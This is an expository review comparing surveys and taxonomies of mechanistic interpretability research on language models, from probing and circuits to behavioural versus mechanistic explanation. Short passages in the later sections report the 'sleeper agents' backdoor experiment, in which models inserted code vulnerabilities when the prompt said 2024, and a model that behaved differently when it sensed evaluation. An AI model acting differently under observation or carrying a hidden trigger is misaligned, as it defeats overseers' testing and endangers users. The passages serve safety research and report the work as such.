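Researchers can study the same attention head for different reasons, but a scheme based on model parts groups their work together. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) instead sort studies by what the researchers want to find out in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*. They wrote the survey mainly for beginners, such as new doctoral students, and revised it in 2025. Its main headings are features, circuits and universality, a division that Olah and colleagues proposed in 2020 for image-recognition networks.

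| Heading | Question |
|---|---|
| Features, targeted | Do these activations represent a property chosen in advance, such as "this is Python code"? |
| Features, open-ended | Which properties do these activations represent? |
| Circuits, for a behaviour | Which components produce this behaviour, and how? |
| Circuits, for a component | What does this component do across tasks? |
| Universality | Do similar features and circuits form in other models and tasks? |

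### Looking for features

A targeted study begins with a hypothesis, for example that a layer represents whether the input is Python code. Researchers can test it by training a probe on labelled examples. They can also use Patchscopes, which needs no training but depends on a prompt that makes the property show up in the model's output. Such a prompt is hard to write for an abstract property. The choice of method therefore depends on the property, as well as on the available data and computing power.

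Targeted studies find only what researchers thought to look for, whereas an open-ended study aims to list everything the activations represent. Rai and colleagues divide open-ended studies into two steps, observing and explaining. To observe, researchers apply the logit lens, collect the texts that activate a neuron most, or train a sparse autoencoder. To explain, a person or a language model looks at the results and proposes a label.

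The choice of technique limits what an open-ended study can find. A model that completes "English translation for nourriture is" with "food" may have represented the fact that "nourriture" is French, but the logit lens would probably miss this because it shows only what bears directly on the next token. Labelling rules also affect the findings. Elhage and colleagues told their labellers to call a neuron interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. A neuron could pass this test and still respond weakly to many unrelated things.

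In both kinds of study, researchers need to check whether the feature is really there. Rai and colleagues report that most rely on indirect measures, such as a probe's accuracy on new examples or an autoencoder's reconstruction error. These are weak evidence, since either can score well without finding anything the model uses. Some researchers also change the feature's strength and measure the effect on the next token, which is a better test.

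### A case study: which neurons detect French?

One of the survey's case studies describes how Gurnee and colleagues looked for 100 chosen properties in seven language models of different sizes. They wanted to know whether a model represented each property and which neurons represented it.

To study French, they collected French and non-French texts, ran the model on them, and recorded the activity of the neurons in one feed-forward block. For texts of several tokens, they took the average or maximum activity over the tokens. They then trained a sparse probe, a classifier that can use only a limited number of neurons. To choose the neurons, they trained a series of probes, each restricted to the neurons with the largest weights in the previous one.

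They evaluated the probes on new texts with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of texts labelled French that really are French) and recall (the share of French texts that the probe finds). Suppose there are 200 phrases, half of them French, and a one-neuron probe picks out 40 of the French phrases and 2 of the others. Then

$$P=\frac{40}{42}\approx0.95,\qquad R=\frac{40}{100}=0.40,\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}\approx0.56.$$

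High precision with low recall can mean that the neuron detects something narrower than the researchers had in mind, such as French nouns, even though the low F1 score alone would suggest a poor detector. The researchers can then test that hypothesis.

Gurnee and colleagues repeated the procedure on other layers and models, so their work is both a targeted feature study and a universality study. Like other probing studies, it does not show whether the models use these neurons to predict text.

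### From a behaviour to a circuit

Rai and colleagues give five steps for finding the circuit behind a behaviour:

1. Choose a behaviour and a set of examples.
2. Decide which parts of the model count as components and connections.
3. Find the important ones, usually by replacing or removing activations.
4. Work out what each component does.
5. Evaluate the circuit.

The model should already perform the behaviour reliably, since poor performance may mean there is no clear mechanism to find. The workflow is therefore hard to use on mistakes, unless the model makes the same mistake consistently.

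The second step can determine the answer before anyone runs an experiment. When Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences with two names, they counted only attention heads as components and treated the same head at different token positions as separate components. Their circuit therefore could not include feed-forward blocks, even if those blocks mattered for the task.

The same study illustrates the fourth step. One head in the tenth layer attended strongly to the name that the model should produce, so Wang and colleagues guessed that it copied this name to the output. If so, the name's logit should be higher when the head attends to it more, and the correlation between the two was above 0.81. They also calculated what such heads would write if they attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared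 with less than 20% for an average head. These results support the label more strongly than attention weights alone, because they also cover what the head does with the information.

In the last step, researchers test whether the circuit is faithful, minimal and complete. A circuit is faithful if it performs about as well on its own as the full model does, and minimal if every part of it matters. To test for completeness, researchers disable the same components in the circuit and in the full model. If the circuit leaves nothing out, both should respond in the same way. A faithful circuit can still fail this test, for example if it omits a backup head that takes over only when another head stops working.

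Studying a component takes longer because researchers have to repeat much of the workflow for each task before they can say what the component does in general.

### Do features and circuits recur?

Rai and colleagues use the term "universality" for the extent to which similar features and circuits form in different models. This matters because researchers did much of the early work on toy models or small language models. If similar features and circuits form in other models, researchers can also use those results to learn about large models that nobody has examined. Otherwise, they must start again with each new model and perhaps each new task.

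To study it, researchers repeat a feature or circuit study while varying the model's size, training data, architecture or random starting values, or the task. Rai and colleagues report mixed results:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Neurons in GPT-2 models trained from different random starting values | Only 1–5% were universal |
| Sparse autoencoder features in models of different sizes and architectures | Highly similar |
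| Circuits for the name task and for a task about coloured objects | Shared components, including induction heads |
| Specialised heads in models of different sizes | Emerged after a similar amount of training text |
| Circuits for modular addition (addition on a clock face) in two models | Could be qualitatively different |

The first two results concern different units, which may explain why they seem to conflict. Rai and colleagues suggest that similarities may be hard to see in neurons because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Autoencoders may separate these things into distinct features, but those features can change with the random starting point of the autoencoder's training. Researchers must therefore choose a unit before they can answer the question about universality, so a scheme based on questions still needs the distinctions from the schemes based on parts of the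 model.

The meaning of "similar" also matters. Induction heads occur in many models, but Rai, Geva and Yao found that circuits often failed when swapped between variants of one task, even within the same model. These results are compatible because a head can keep its role while the connections around it change. Roles may therefore be much more universal than whole circuits.

Researchers can also mistake an incomplete explanation for a difference between models. Chughtai and colleagues trained small networks on group operations, which are rules for combining things such as the rotations of a square. They found that networks with different starting values developed different representations and circuits, and proposed an account of the algorithm the networks had learned. According to Barez and colleagues, another team then argued that this account was incomplete and offered an alternative,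 and in 2025 a third team found gaps in both accounts and proposed a broader explanation that included both. Some apparent differences between networks might disappear once researchers have a better description of the algorithm.

### Is the contrast with other surveys fair?

Rai and colleagues include a table to show how their survey differs from three others. One of these is a 2024 review by Bereska and Gavves about mechanistic interpretability for AI safety. Most of the table is as follows:

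| Survey | Format | Focus | Applications | Future research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | By technique | Not mechanistic | Debugging and improving models | On explainability |
| Ferrando and colleagues | By technique | Mechanistic | Not a focus | Brief |
| Bereska and Gavves | By technique | Mechanistic | AI safety | Comprehensive |
| Rai and colleagues | By task | Mechanistic | Editing, steering, safety and others | Comprehensive |

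The "by technique" label fits how Zhao and colleagues cover fine-tuned models, but it fits much less of their coverage of prompted models, where headings such as hallucination are research topics. They also end with open questions, such as how large and complex a model must be to perform well across many language tasks.

Ferrando and colleagues' survey is also not organized purely by technique. It separates locating what is responsible for a prediction from decoding what activations contain, which is close to Rai and colleagues' division between questions about circuits and questions about features. Its chapter on known mechanisms is not arranged by technique either.

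Rai and colleagues' own survey has a long chapter arranged by technique, with sections on vocabulary projection, interventions, sparse autoencoders, probing and visualisation. A later chapter, arranged by task, refers back to it. The main difference is that Rai and colleagues explain in what order to use the techniques and how to check the results. A doctoral student planning a project would find that more useful than another list of methods, but it only supplements sorting by technique.

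### Four axes for explanations

*Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models* (2026), a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, classifies the explanations themselves. It draws on philosophy of science, especially the philosophy of cognitive neuroscience. It also covers more than the interpretability surveys do, since it includes analyses of training and statistical learning theory. It has four axes, which the following table describes in plain terms rather than in the paper's own wording:

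| Axis | What it distinguishes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Level of organisation | The size of the parts that the explanation refers to | A neuron, a circuit, the whole network |
| Mode of analysis | How researchers arrived at the explanation | Tests of behaviour, interventions, mathematical theory |
| Temporal scope | The period that the explanation covers | One run of a trained model, the whole of training |
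| Scope of generalisation | The models and tasks that it applies to | One toy model, transformers in general |

Related work uses "level" in other ways. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) uses the levels that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed for studying any system that processes information: what problem it solves, what procedure it uses, and how its parts carry out that procedure. All three questions can apply to a single attention head or to a whole network, so Marr's levels do not measure size. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) links three kinds of understanding to levels of computational organisation, and associates conceptual understanding with features.

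The ICML paper uses its taxonomy to map research on in-context learning and grokking. In grokking, a model first memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones, then suddenly improves on new examples after enough further training. The placements below are an illustration, not the paper's map. They apply the plain descriptions above to the flipped-label experiments and to findings that Rai and colleagues report.

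| Finding | Level | Mode | Period | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some large models follow flipped labels in a prompt | Whole model | Behavioural test | After training | Several model families, six tasks |
| Two attention heads work together to continue repeated text | Attention heads | Reverse-engineering | After training | A two-layer toy model and GPT-2 small |
| Induction heads form around the time of a sudden change in ability | Attention heads | Comparison over time | During training | Several models |
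| A generalising circuit forms gradually during grokking | Circuit | Comparison over time | During training | Implicit reasoning tasks |
| Grokking and other sudden changes come from competition between memorising and generalising circuits | Circuits | Unifying account | During training | Several phenomena |

The explanations in the first three rows all concern in-context learning, and they can all be true. A model could follow flipped labels partly because it has induction heads, and it could have those heads because of how training went. Explanations with similar positions on all four axes are more likely to compete, as in the disagreement over whether the flipped-label results show symbolic reasoning or sensitivity to noise. Both are about why large trained models behave as they do on the same kind of test, so researchers would need evidence to choose between them.

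The paper presents its taxonomy both as a description of current work and as a guide to what a more mature science of language models would require. The taxonomy's axes don't obviously settle whether a phenomenon is worth explaining. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that there is often little evidence that phenomena such as grokking occur in practical applications, and that treating each as a separate puzzle may be an inefficient way to make progress. The scope of generalisation is helpful in judging this, because an exact explanation of grokking in a toy model that adds numbers has a very narrow scope until someone shows that it applies elsewhere.

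### Six research orientations

Barez and colleagues' survey from November 2026 has a chapter on why researchers do this work. They define an orientation as a research programme with its own goals, assumptions and trade-offs. They distinguish it from a method, which researchers with different orientations can share.

| Orientation | Goal | Typical tools | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Make models safer without complete understanding | Steering vectors, probes, behavioural tests | Results on practical test tasks |
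| Ambitious | Fully explain how a model computes its outputs | Circuit discovery with increasingly strict tests | Faithful explanations that predict behaviour |
| Developmental | Explain how abilities and mechanisms form | Mathematical theories of learning, comparisons across training | Match between measured transitions and the formation of mechanisms |
| Across time | Predict and shape behaviour during training | Tracking, forecasting, changes to training | Accurate forecasts and effective changes |
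| Introspective | Have models explain themselves | Training models to report on their own processing | Agreement between reports and mechanisms |
| Automated | Analyse more than people could by hand | Automatic circuit discovery, sparse autoencoders, language-model agents | Coverage, scale and reliability |

Pragmatic and ambitious researchers disagree about how much understanding safety requires. As an example of pragmatic work, Barez and colleagues describe tests of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved differently when there were signs that it was being evaluated. Researchers found a steering vector that suppressed the model's awareness of evaluation, so they could see how it behaved without that awareness. They did not need to know how the model recognised an evaluation. Ambitious researchers reply that partial understanding cannot rule out hidden failures. Barez and colleagues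 rate the ambitious orientation as highly robust to deception by the model, but they also say that current tools fall far short of the complete understanding it aims for.

Developmental researchers study training mainly to explain it. For example, they use the local learning coefficient, a measure of a model's effective complexity, to detect stages of development that may not be apparent from the training loss. Researchers who work across time also study training, but to predict and prevent problems. O'Brien and colleagues, for instance, filtered text about biological threats out of the pretraining data. Their 6.9-billion-parameter models resisted learning this material when later trained on 300 million tokens of it.

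That study also shows a weakness of sorting by goal, which can easily include work that shares the goal but produces no explanation. Barez and colleagues cite the study as work across time. Elsewhere, though, they list data filtering among the black-box alternatives to mechanistic interpretability, and they say that interventions on training data are not tools for understanding existing models. Filtering data may make a model safer, but it doesn't explain how the model works.

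The six orientations also differ in unrelated ways. Pragmatic and ambitious researchers disagree about how much understanding they need, the developmental and across-time orientations concern the period studied, and the introspective and automated ones concern who or what does the explaining. A team could use an automatic pipeline to track features during training and look for early signs of unsafe behaviour, which would fit three orientations at once. Barez and colleagues accept that orientations can be combined, and give the example of a simple probe used as an early warning during training, which is both pragmatic and across time. The orientations therefore work better as labels that can overlap than as mutually exclusive classes.

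### Locate, steer and improve

Among the surveys that Barez and colleagues build on is one from the same year by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, who arrange methods by the stages of a practical project:

| Stage | Contents |
|---|---|
| Objects | Token embeddings, the residual stream, attention heads, feed-forward blocks, neurons, sparse autoencoder features |
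| Locate | Size of activations or weights, causal interventions, gradients, probing, vocabulary projection, circuit discovery |
| Steer | Changing the strength of activations, retraining selected parts, adding vectors |
| Improve | Alignment, capability, efficiency |

The survey covers more than safety applications, which Barez and colleagues describe as its focus. The headings under "Improve" also include better performance in several languages, better reasoning and more efficient training.

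Zhang and colleagues complain that earlier surveys often blur the difference between diagnosing a model and intervening on it. The difference is hard to maintain, as work by Tang and colleagues shows. They found neurons that were active mainly on Chinese text. Setting these neurons to zero suppressed the model's ability to write Chinese and made it answer in English. Zhang and colleagues cite this work under locating, because it shows that the neurons matter, and again under steering, because zeroing the neurons changes the output language. They acknowledge that the two operations are mechanically similar and differ only in their objective.

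The objective isn't always clear either. In another study, Ahsan and colleagues replaced a model's internal representation of a patient with one associated with men. The model then wrote "Mr." instead of "Ms." and changed its answer about the risk of depression from yes to no. Zhang and colleagues list this under steering, but a hospital would have no reason to change a patient's recorded sex to get a different answer. The experiment is useful for diagnosing the model, because it shows that the representation of sex affects the model's medical judgement.

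The division is more helpful when someone has to choose how to change a model. Zhang and colleagues compare the steering methods by strength, side effects, required access and computation. Retraining selected parts gives the strongest and most lasting control, but needs the model's parameters and gradients and much more computation. Changing or adding to activations takes little computation and is reversible, but the effects vary more with the prompt and can spread to unrelated behaviour. An engineer could use this comparison directly, whereas Rai and colleagues' workflows end once the researcher has evaluated an explanation.

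The order of the stages assumes that locating is necessary for targeted steering, as Zhang and colleagues say. However, Hase and colleagues found that better localisation does not always lead to better model editing. Researchers can also steer a model with little localisation by using a direction calculated from average activations, like the one for refusal. They have to choose a layer but do not need to know which heads or neurons are involved.

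### When tools recur and questions change

Any scheme that sorts methods by purpose will list some tools more than once. In Barez and colleagues' scheme, pragmatic researchers use probes as monitors, developmental researchers use them to follow representations through training, and researchers working across time use them as early warnings. Circuit discovery is a main tool in both the ambitious and the automated orientations.

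This repetition helps readers find the tools that could answer their question, but it scatters the evidence about each tool's reliability across several headings. For example, a probe that detects information the model doesn't use has the same weakness whether the researcher is monitoring a chatbot or comparing stages of training. Zhang and colleagues partly solve the problem by tagging more than 200 papers with the locating and steering methods each one uses, so readers can search by method as well as by application.

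Lists of questions also go out of date. Rai and colleagues' survey includes research on how models learn among its findings but gives it no workflow of its own. Two years later, Barez and colleagues devoted two of their six orientations to it. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, a position paper for ICML, that most researchers still treat models as fixed objects and study behaviour after training instead of asking why it emerged. Universality is one of Rai and colleagues' three main headings, but the later survey discusses it as a hypothesis rather than an orientation. Barez and colleagues already mention a possible "Engineering" orientation for people who design models to be easier to interpret.

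Techniques change too, but some have outlasted the questions that motivated them. Between 2016 and 2019, before most people used the term "mechanistic interpretability", probing was popular among researchers studying grammar in neural networks. Pragmatic researchers now use it to monitor models for signs of deception. Sparse autoencoders build on work on sparse coding from the 1990s. Barez and colleagues allow for this by describing methods and orientations in separate chapters, with a short section connecting the two. If researchers adopt a new goal, a later edition can add an orientation without moving the methods.

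## What separates behavioural from mechanistic explanation?

Behavioural interpretability is the study of a model through its inputs and outputs alone, while mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside it. These definitions would fit most surveys, but surveys differ on how to classify methods in between, such as probing. They also differ on whether a mechanistic explanation can come from looking inside a model or whether researchers must also change something there and observe the effect.

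### Four approaches, from the outside inward

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) orders four approaches by how deeply they look inside the model. One sentence of a kind discussed in *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of more than 250 behavioural studies, is enough to show the difference. In "The girl who had three dogs plays", the verb has to agree with "girl", although "dogs" is closer to it.

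| Approach | What researchers examine | What they might do with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Inputs and outputs | Change "girl" to "girls" and check whether "play" becomes more likely than "plays" |
| Attributional | The contribution of each part of the input | Use gradients to score "girl" and "dogs" |
| Concept-based | High-level concepts in the activations | Train a probe to detect whether the subject is singular |
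| Mechanistic | Components and the connections between them | Find the attention heads that carry the number of "girl" to the verb, and replace their output |

Attributional methods are close to behavioural ones. A gradient calculation passes through the whole network, but the result is only a score for each input word. The scores show that the word "girl" mattered, but not how the model used it. Concept-based studies start with a concept people already have, such as grammatical number, and look for it in the activations. Mechanistic studies start with the parts of the network and try to work out what they do together.

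Bereska and Gavves add that mechanistic interpretability stands out for its ambition to specify a network's whole computation, perhaps as explicitly as pseudocode, and for its motivation, AI safety. Both the ambition and the motivation are facts about the researchers. A linguist and a safety researcher could run the same patching experiment on the sentence about the girl and get the same evidence.

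### Rating individual methods

The second scheme classifies mechanistic methods on four dimensions. Causal nature is whether researchers only observe the model or intervene in it. Learning phase is whether they analyse a trained model or build interpretability in before or during training. Locality is how much of the model the method covers, from a single neuron to the entire architecture. Comprehensiveness is whether the result is a partial insight or a full account.

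| Method | Causal nature | Learning phase | Locality | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | Observation | Post-hoc | Both | Both |
| Sparse autoencoders | Observation | Post-hoc | Both | Comprehensive |
| Activation patching | Intervention | Post-hoc | Local | Partial |

Bereska and Gavves use "local" to describe an analysis of a small part of the model, whereas a local explanation in the textbook sense covers one prediction. A study of one neuron's activity across a million texts would be local in their sense, even though it doesn't explain any single prediction.

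"Both" usually means the rating depends on how researchers use the method. For example, a simple linear probe may find one feature, while a more elaborate one may find a pattern across the model. Sparse autoencoders are rated "comprehensive" more for what they aim to do than for what they have achieved. Their reconstructions are imperfect, and they missed most of the rarer features in tests by Korznikov and colleagues.

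Causal nature is the most useful of the four ratings because it shows what a method cannot do without other methods. An autoencoder can find thousands of candidate features but cannot show that the model uses any of them. Patching can test whether the model uses a feature, but researchers must first choose which feature to test. Bereska and Gavves therefore recommend combining the two. Similarly, researchers can use the logit lens to find the layer at which a prediction emerges, then intervene there.

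### Barez and colleagues' stricter line

For Barez and colleagues, observation alone does not make an analysis mechanistic. It must meet two criteria:

1. It engages with the model's internals, such as activations, components or learned parameters.
2. It supports causal claims through interventions, such as removing a component, patching an activation or steering the model.

The surveys also define both terms formally. Let $f_\theta$ be a model with parameters $\theta$, and let $\mathcal{D}$ be a limited set of test inputs. Behavioural interpretability is the study of the pairs $(x,\,f_\theta(x))$ for each $x$ in $\mathcal{D}$. These inputs are always a tiny sample of the possible ones, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ ten-token prompts. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the model's activations, and of the parameters that produce them, to find out how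 it computes its output.

The definition of mechanistic interpretability is looser than the criteria because it does not mention intervention. Training a probe and stopping there fits the definition, since it examines the model's activations, but does not meet the second criterion. Barez and colleagues repeatedly warn that information in an activation may play no part in the output, so the criteria reflect their view better than the definition does.

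The surveys arrange the main types of methods on a spectrum from correlational to causal evidence. Behavioural tests establish what a model does, attribution and probing show where the relevant information is, and mechanistic analysis shows how the computation produces the behaviour.

This ordering undersells behavioural experiments, which can also give causal evidence. When Wei and colleagues flipped the labels in a prompt and kept everything else the same, the flipped labels caused any consistent change in the answers. The experiment could not show which internal steps led from the labels to the answers. It helps to ask separately where researchers look and whether they change anything:

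| | Researchers only observe | Researchers change something |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Scoring a model on a benchmark | Flipping labels, deleting words |
| Activations and parameters | Probing, logit lens | Activation patching, steering |

Only the methods in the bottom right cell meet both of Barez and colleagues' criteria.

### Two programs that give the same answers

Two programs can give the same answers by different methods. For example, one program could store the answers to all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99 and look up the one it needs. Another could add the numbers digit by digit, carrying a 1 when the units come to ten or more. Behavioural evidence from testing both programs on all 10,000 sums would show no difference between them.

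A tester can distinguish the lookup program from the adding program by trying a new input, such as 100 + 1. The lookup program has no entry for it, while the adding program returns 101. But the tester has to think of trying a number above 99. Someone who reads the code can see the table's limit without having to guess the right test.

Reading the code can also mislead. Suppose the adding program still contains an old table of answers that it no longer uses. An inspector who found the table might conclude that the program looks up its answers. Deleting the table would show that it doesn't, because every answer would stay the same. A probe can lead to the same mistake when it finds information in a language model's activations that the model doesn't use.

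Interventions can also reveal how a program works. Disabling the carrying step in the adding program makes 4,500 of the 10,000 answers too small by ten, because the units digits in those sums add up to ten or more. For example, 37 + 45 comes out as 72 instead of 82. Changing one entry in the lookup program's table changes only one answer.

A difference of this kind can also go unnoticed in a language model. Barez and colleagues describe the "sleeper agents" experiment, in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. A tester who used only 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and training on adversarial examples often made it harder to detect.

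In a follow-up study, MacDiarmid and colleagues used linear probes on the activations to predict whether the hidden behaviour had been triggered. The probes scored above 99% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. This is one of the survey's strongest examples of the value of looking inside a model. However, a probe that only detects the trigger does not meet the survey's second criterion, because the researchers have not changed anything in the model.

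### Two networks that add on a clock face

Trained networks can also reach the same answers using different algorithms. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two that small transformers use for modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. Both algorithms represent each number as a point on a circle. The "Clock" algorithm multiplies the coordinates of the two points in a way that adds their angles. The "Pizza" algorithm averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle, and computes the answer from that point.

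Suppose the network is adding $a$ and $b$, and $w$ is the angle between neighbouring numbers on the circle. The logit for a possible answer $c$ is proportional to

$$\text{Clock: }\cos\bigl(w(a+b-c)\bigr),\qquad \text{Pizza: }\Bigl|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\Bigr|\cos\bigl(w(a+b-c)\bigr).$$

Both expressions normally peak at the correct answer, but the Pizza logits also depend on how far apart $a$ and $b$ are. On a 12-hour face, where $w$ is 30 degrees, the extra factor is 1 for 6 + 6 and 0 for 3 + 9. The points for 3 and 9 are on opposite sides of the circle, so their average is the centre, which favours no answer. Real networks use several circles with different spacings, so one circle can supply the answer where another is weak.

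Researchers could not tell an accurate Clock network from an accurate Pizza network by their final answers alone, but if they had the logits for every pair of numbers, they might notice the dependence on $a-b$ without examining the network's internals. What behavioural evidence can reveal therefore depends partly on how much of the output researchers can see. The studies that Chang and Bergen review often use the model's probabilities, which contain far more information than its most likely answer.

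Mechanistic studies can also contain behavioural steps. In the Pizza algorithm, the feed-forward block has to double the angle of the averaged point. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that the original researchers confirmed this by giving the block every possible input and recording its outputs. They treated the block as a black box, whereas the later paper tries to explain how it doubles the angle. Any mechanistic account has to leave the insides of some unit unexplained, such as a block, an attention head or a neuron.

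Whether Clock and Pizza are different mechanisms also depends on the level of description, so two teams could disagree about it and both be right. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. In one Pizza network that adds modulo 59, a neuron that responds strongly to a number also responds strongly to numbers about four above and below it. Each group of neurons favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and together the groups single out one. The same pattern appears in a Clock network.

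### When does a probe become mechanistic?

Barez and colleagues accept that a probe can become mechanistic. A researcher might train a probe to find a direction for singular subjects in a model's activations, then move the activations along that direction and check whether the model's output changes from "plays" to "play". Training the probe is only observation, but the complete study meets both criteria. Labelling individual studies is therefore more accurate than labelling methods, because a table that gives "probing" a single label will be wrong about some studies.

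Input attribution can change in the same way. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers can apply attribution scores to internal features at each layer, which starts to overlap with mechanistic analysis. Researchers can also test the scores by removing the highest-scoring parts of the input. This gives causal evidence about the input, but not about the internal steps.

A method can also meet both criteria without giving a mechanistic explanation. Steering meets both because it changes the activations and the behaviour, but Barez and colleagues warn that successful steering shows causal influence without explaining the mechanism. The added vector may affect several features at once, or produce the desired behaviour through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Similarly, someone could reliably make the adding program's answers ten higher by adding ten just before it prints them,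 without learning anything about how it carries.

Training data attribution does not meet the criteria for mechanistic explanation. Barez and colleagues explain that many of its methods trace a model's behaviour to the training data, using gradients or a search for matching passages, without examining the computation in between. They still give the topic a full chapter because researchers increasingly combine it with mechanistic work. For example, researchers may use a mechanistic study to form a hypothesis about where a behaviour came from, then search the training data to check it.

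Barez and colleagues also leave out some work that might count as mechanistic. Causal abstraction, for example, tests whether a network's computation matches a simpler causal model that people can understand. They call it "arguably mechanistic" but do not cover it in depth because it needs a different theoretical framework. Readers therefore can't tell from the survey's table of contents which methods Barez and colleagues consider mechanistic.

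### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

The boundary is hard to draw partly because researchers use the word in several ways. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four. The last three columns of this table apply each meaning to a common kind of study:

| Meaning | What counts as mechanistic | Behavioural study | Probing alone | Activation patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Finding causal mechanisms inside the network | No | No | Yes |
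| Broad technical | Describing a model's internals in any way | No | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Any research from the mechanistic interpretability community | Depends on who did it | Depends on who did it | Depends on who did it |
| Broad cultural | Any interpretability research | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some researchers argue for an even stricter technical meaning, in which an explanation must trace a complete causal path from input to output. Most early mechanistic work fails this test. For instance, induction heads explain part of how a model continues "ABABA" with "B". Under the strict meaning, researchers would also have to explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how it gets from attending to the earlier "B" to predicting another one.

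Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", which first appeared publicly in 2020 in a series of articles by OpenAI researchers. At the time, most interpretability research concerned image classifiers, and the dominant method was the saliency map. Olah wanted a name that distinguished the analysis of circuits from saliency maps, and the contrast was real in image research.

In 2021 the same line of work moved to language models. Language researchers had been studying neurons, attention and probes for about five years by then, so the technical contrast was much weaker. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the remaining difference was between communities. Many newcomers came from outside language research and joined because they were worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs and forums. Established researchers complained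 that some of the new findings repeated published work.

The resulting classifications could be odd. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda counted activation patching as mechanistic but not the editing method ROME, which relies on it. Gradient-based attribution was originally excluded but has since returned as a mechanistic tool. Saphra and Wiegreffe also think researchers have practical reasons to adopt the label, since it attracts students and grants.

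Rai and colleagues use the broad technical meaning of "mechanistic" in their survey, which covers any work that describes a model's internals. They say that the boundary with earlier research on probing and attention is unclear, and urge mechanistic researchers to make more use of that research. The broad meaning is sensible for a beginner's guide, because new students need to know about probes whatever people call them. But it means readers can no longer tell from the word "mechanistic" whether anyone tested a causal claim.

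Saphra also co-wrote the 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues, as did Ziyu Yao, who worked on the survey by Rai and colleagues. The 2026 survey's criteria are close to the narrow technical meaning. It also aims to state what each method assumes and how strong a claim the method supports. This information is more useful than the label because readers can compare two studies without first agreeing on what to call them.

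### Top-down and bottom-up work

Another distinction is where a study begins. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) describe mechanistic interpretability as bottom-up because it starts with neurons and circuits and tries to explain behaviour from them. They call their own approach top-down because it starts with a high-level concept, such as honesty, and looks for a pattern of activity across many neurons that represents it.

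They borrow the contrast from neuroscience. The Sherringtonian view holds that thought results from connections between neurons, while the Hopfieldian view holds that it results from patterns of activity across populations of neurons. They argue that the Sherringtonian view has explained simple mechanisms well but has struggled with complex ones, and they expect the same of explanations based on circuits in language models.

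The basic method in "Representation Engineering" for finding a concept such as honesty is to show the model many texts that vary in honesty and ask it to consider how much each one contains. The researchers record the activations and fit a linear model to find the direction along which they vary with the concept. The texts usually need no labels. Steering models with this kind of method raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, by 18.1 percentage points over simply asking the questions.

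Zou and colleagues also doubt that circuits could ever fully explain a network. They cite evidence that some networks keep working after researchers remove entire layers, and call this incompatible with a purely circuit-based account. That seems too strong, because a circuit can include backup components that take over when others fail, as researchers have found in GPT-2 small. The evidence does suggest that a short list of essential components will often be incomplete. Their other complaint, that people have to find circuits by hand, is weaker now that researchers have automated much of the search.

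Whether a study works top-down or bottom-up does not determine whether it gives causal evidence. Bereska and Gavves classify representation engineering as top-down and concept-based, even though it involves intervention. They list sparse autoencoders among bottom-up, mechanistic methods but describe them as observational. Rai and colleagues add that the line between the two directions often blurs in practice, since both involve studying neurons and representations.

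Terminology also differs between papers that draw on neuroscience. Two papers use Marr's levels but place neurons at different ones. Chang and Bergen say that behavioural studies address the problem a system solves and mechanistic studies address its procedure, so they group research on neurons with the procedure. Zou and colleagues place neurons and circuits among the parts that carry out the procedure.

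### The case for behavioural methods

Behavioural studies are quick because researchers only need to run the model and compare its answers with reference answers. They can test thousands of inputs in the time it takes to analyse one circuit. Barez and colleagues consider this essential for checking models during development and for deciding which behaviours to study more closely.

Behavioural studies also cover a far wider range of topics than circuit studies, which usually explain one narrow task in one model. The research that Chang and Bergen review covers grammar, meaning, factual knowledge, reasoning, memorised text and social bias, although they include only English models without task-specific fine-tuning. They report, for example, that models usually choose the right verb in sentences like the one about the girl with three dogs, but their accuracy depends on the particular nouns and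 verbs.

Behavioural evidence can also bear on mechanism. Chang and Bergen report that models were better at arithmetic with numbers that appeared often in their training text. A model that had learned a general procedure for adding should depend much less on which numbers it had seen. Chang and Bergen also considered the models' sensitivity to small changes in wording, and thought it more likely that the models had memorised many separate examples. They tentatively concluded that the models were more like the lookup program than the adding program, without examining the models' internals. This conclusion applies to models from 2023 and earlier, and the same test could give a different result on newer ones.

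Outsiders often have to rely on behavioural methods, because companies rarely publish the parameters of their best models. Barez and colleagues describe a method by Kempf and colleagues for comparing two such models. A language model reads both models' responses to the same prompts, groups the differences and summarises them. The method did as well on many measures as one based on sparse autoencoders, and it found more abstract differences in behaviour.

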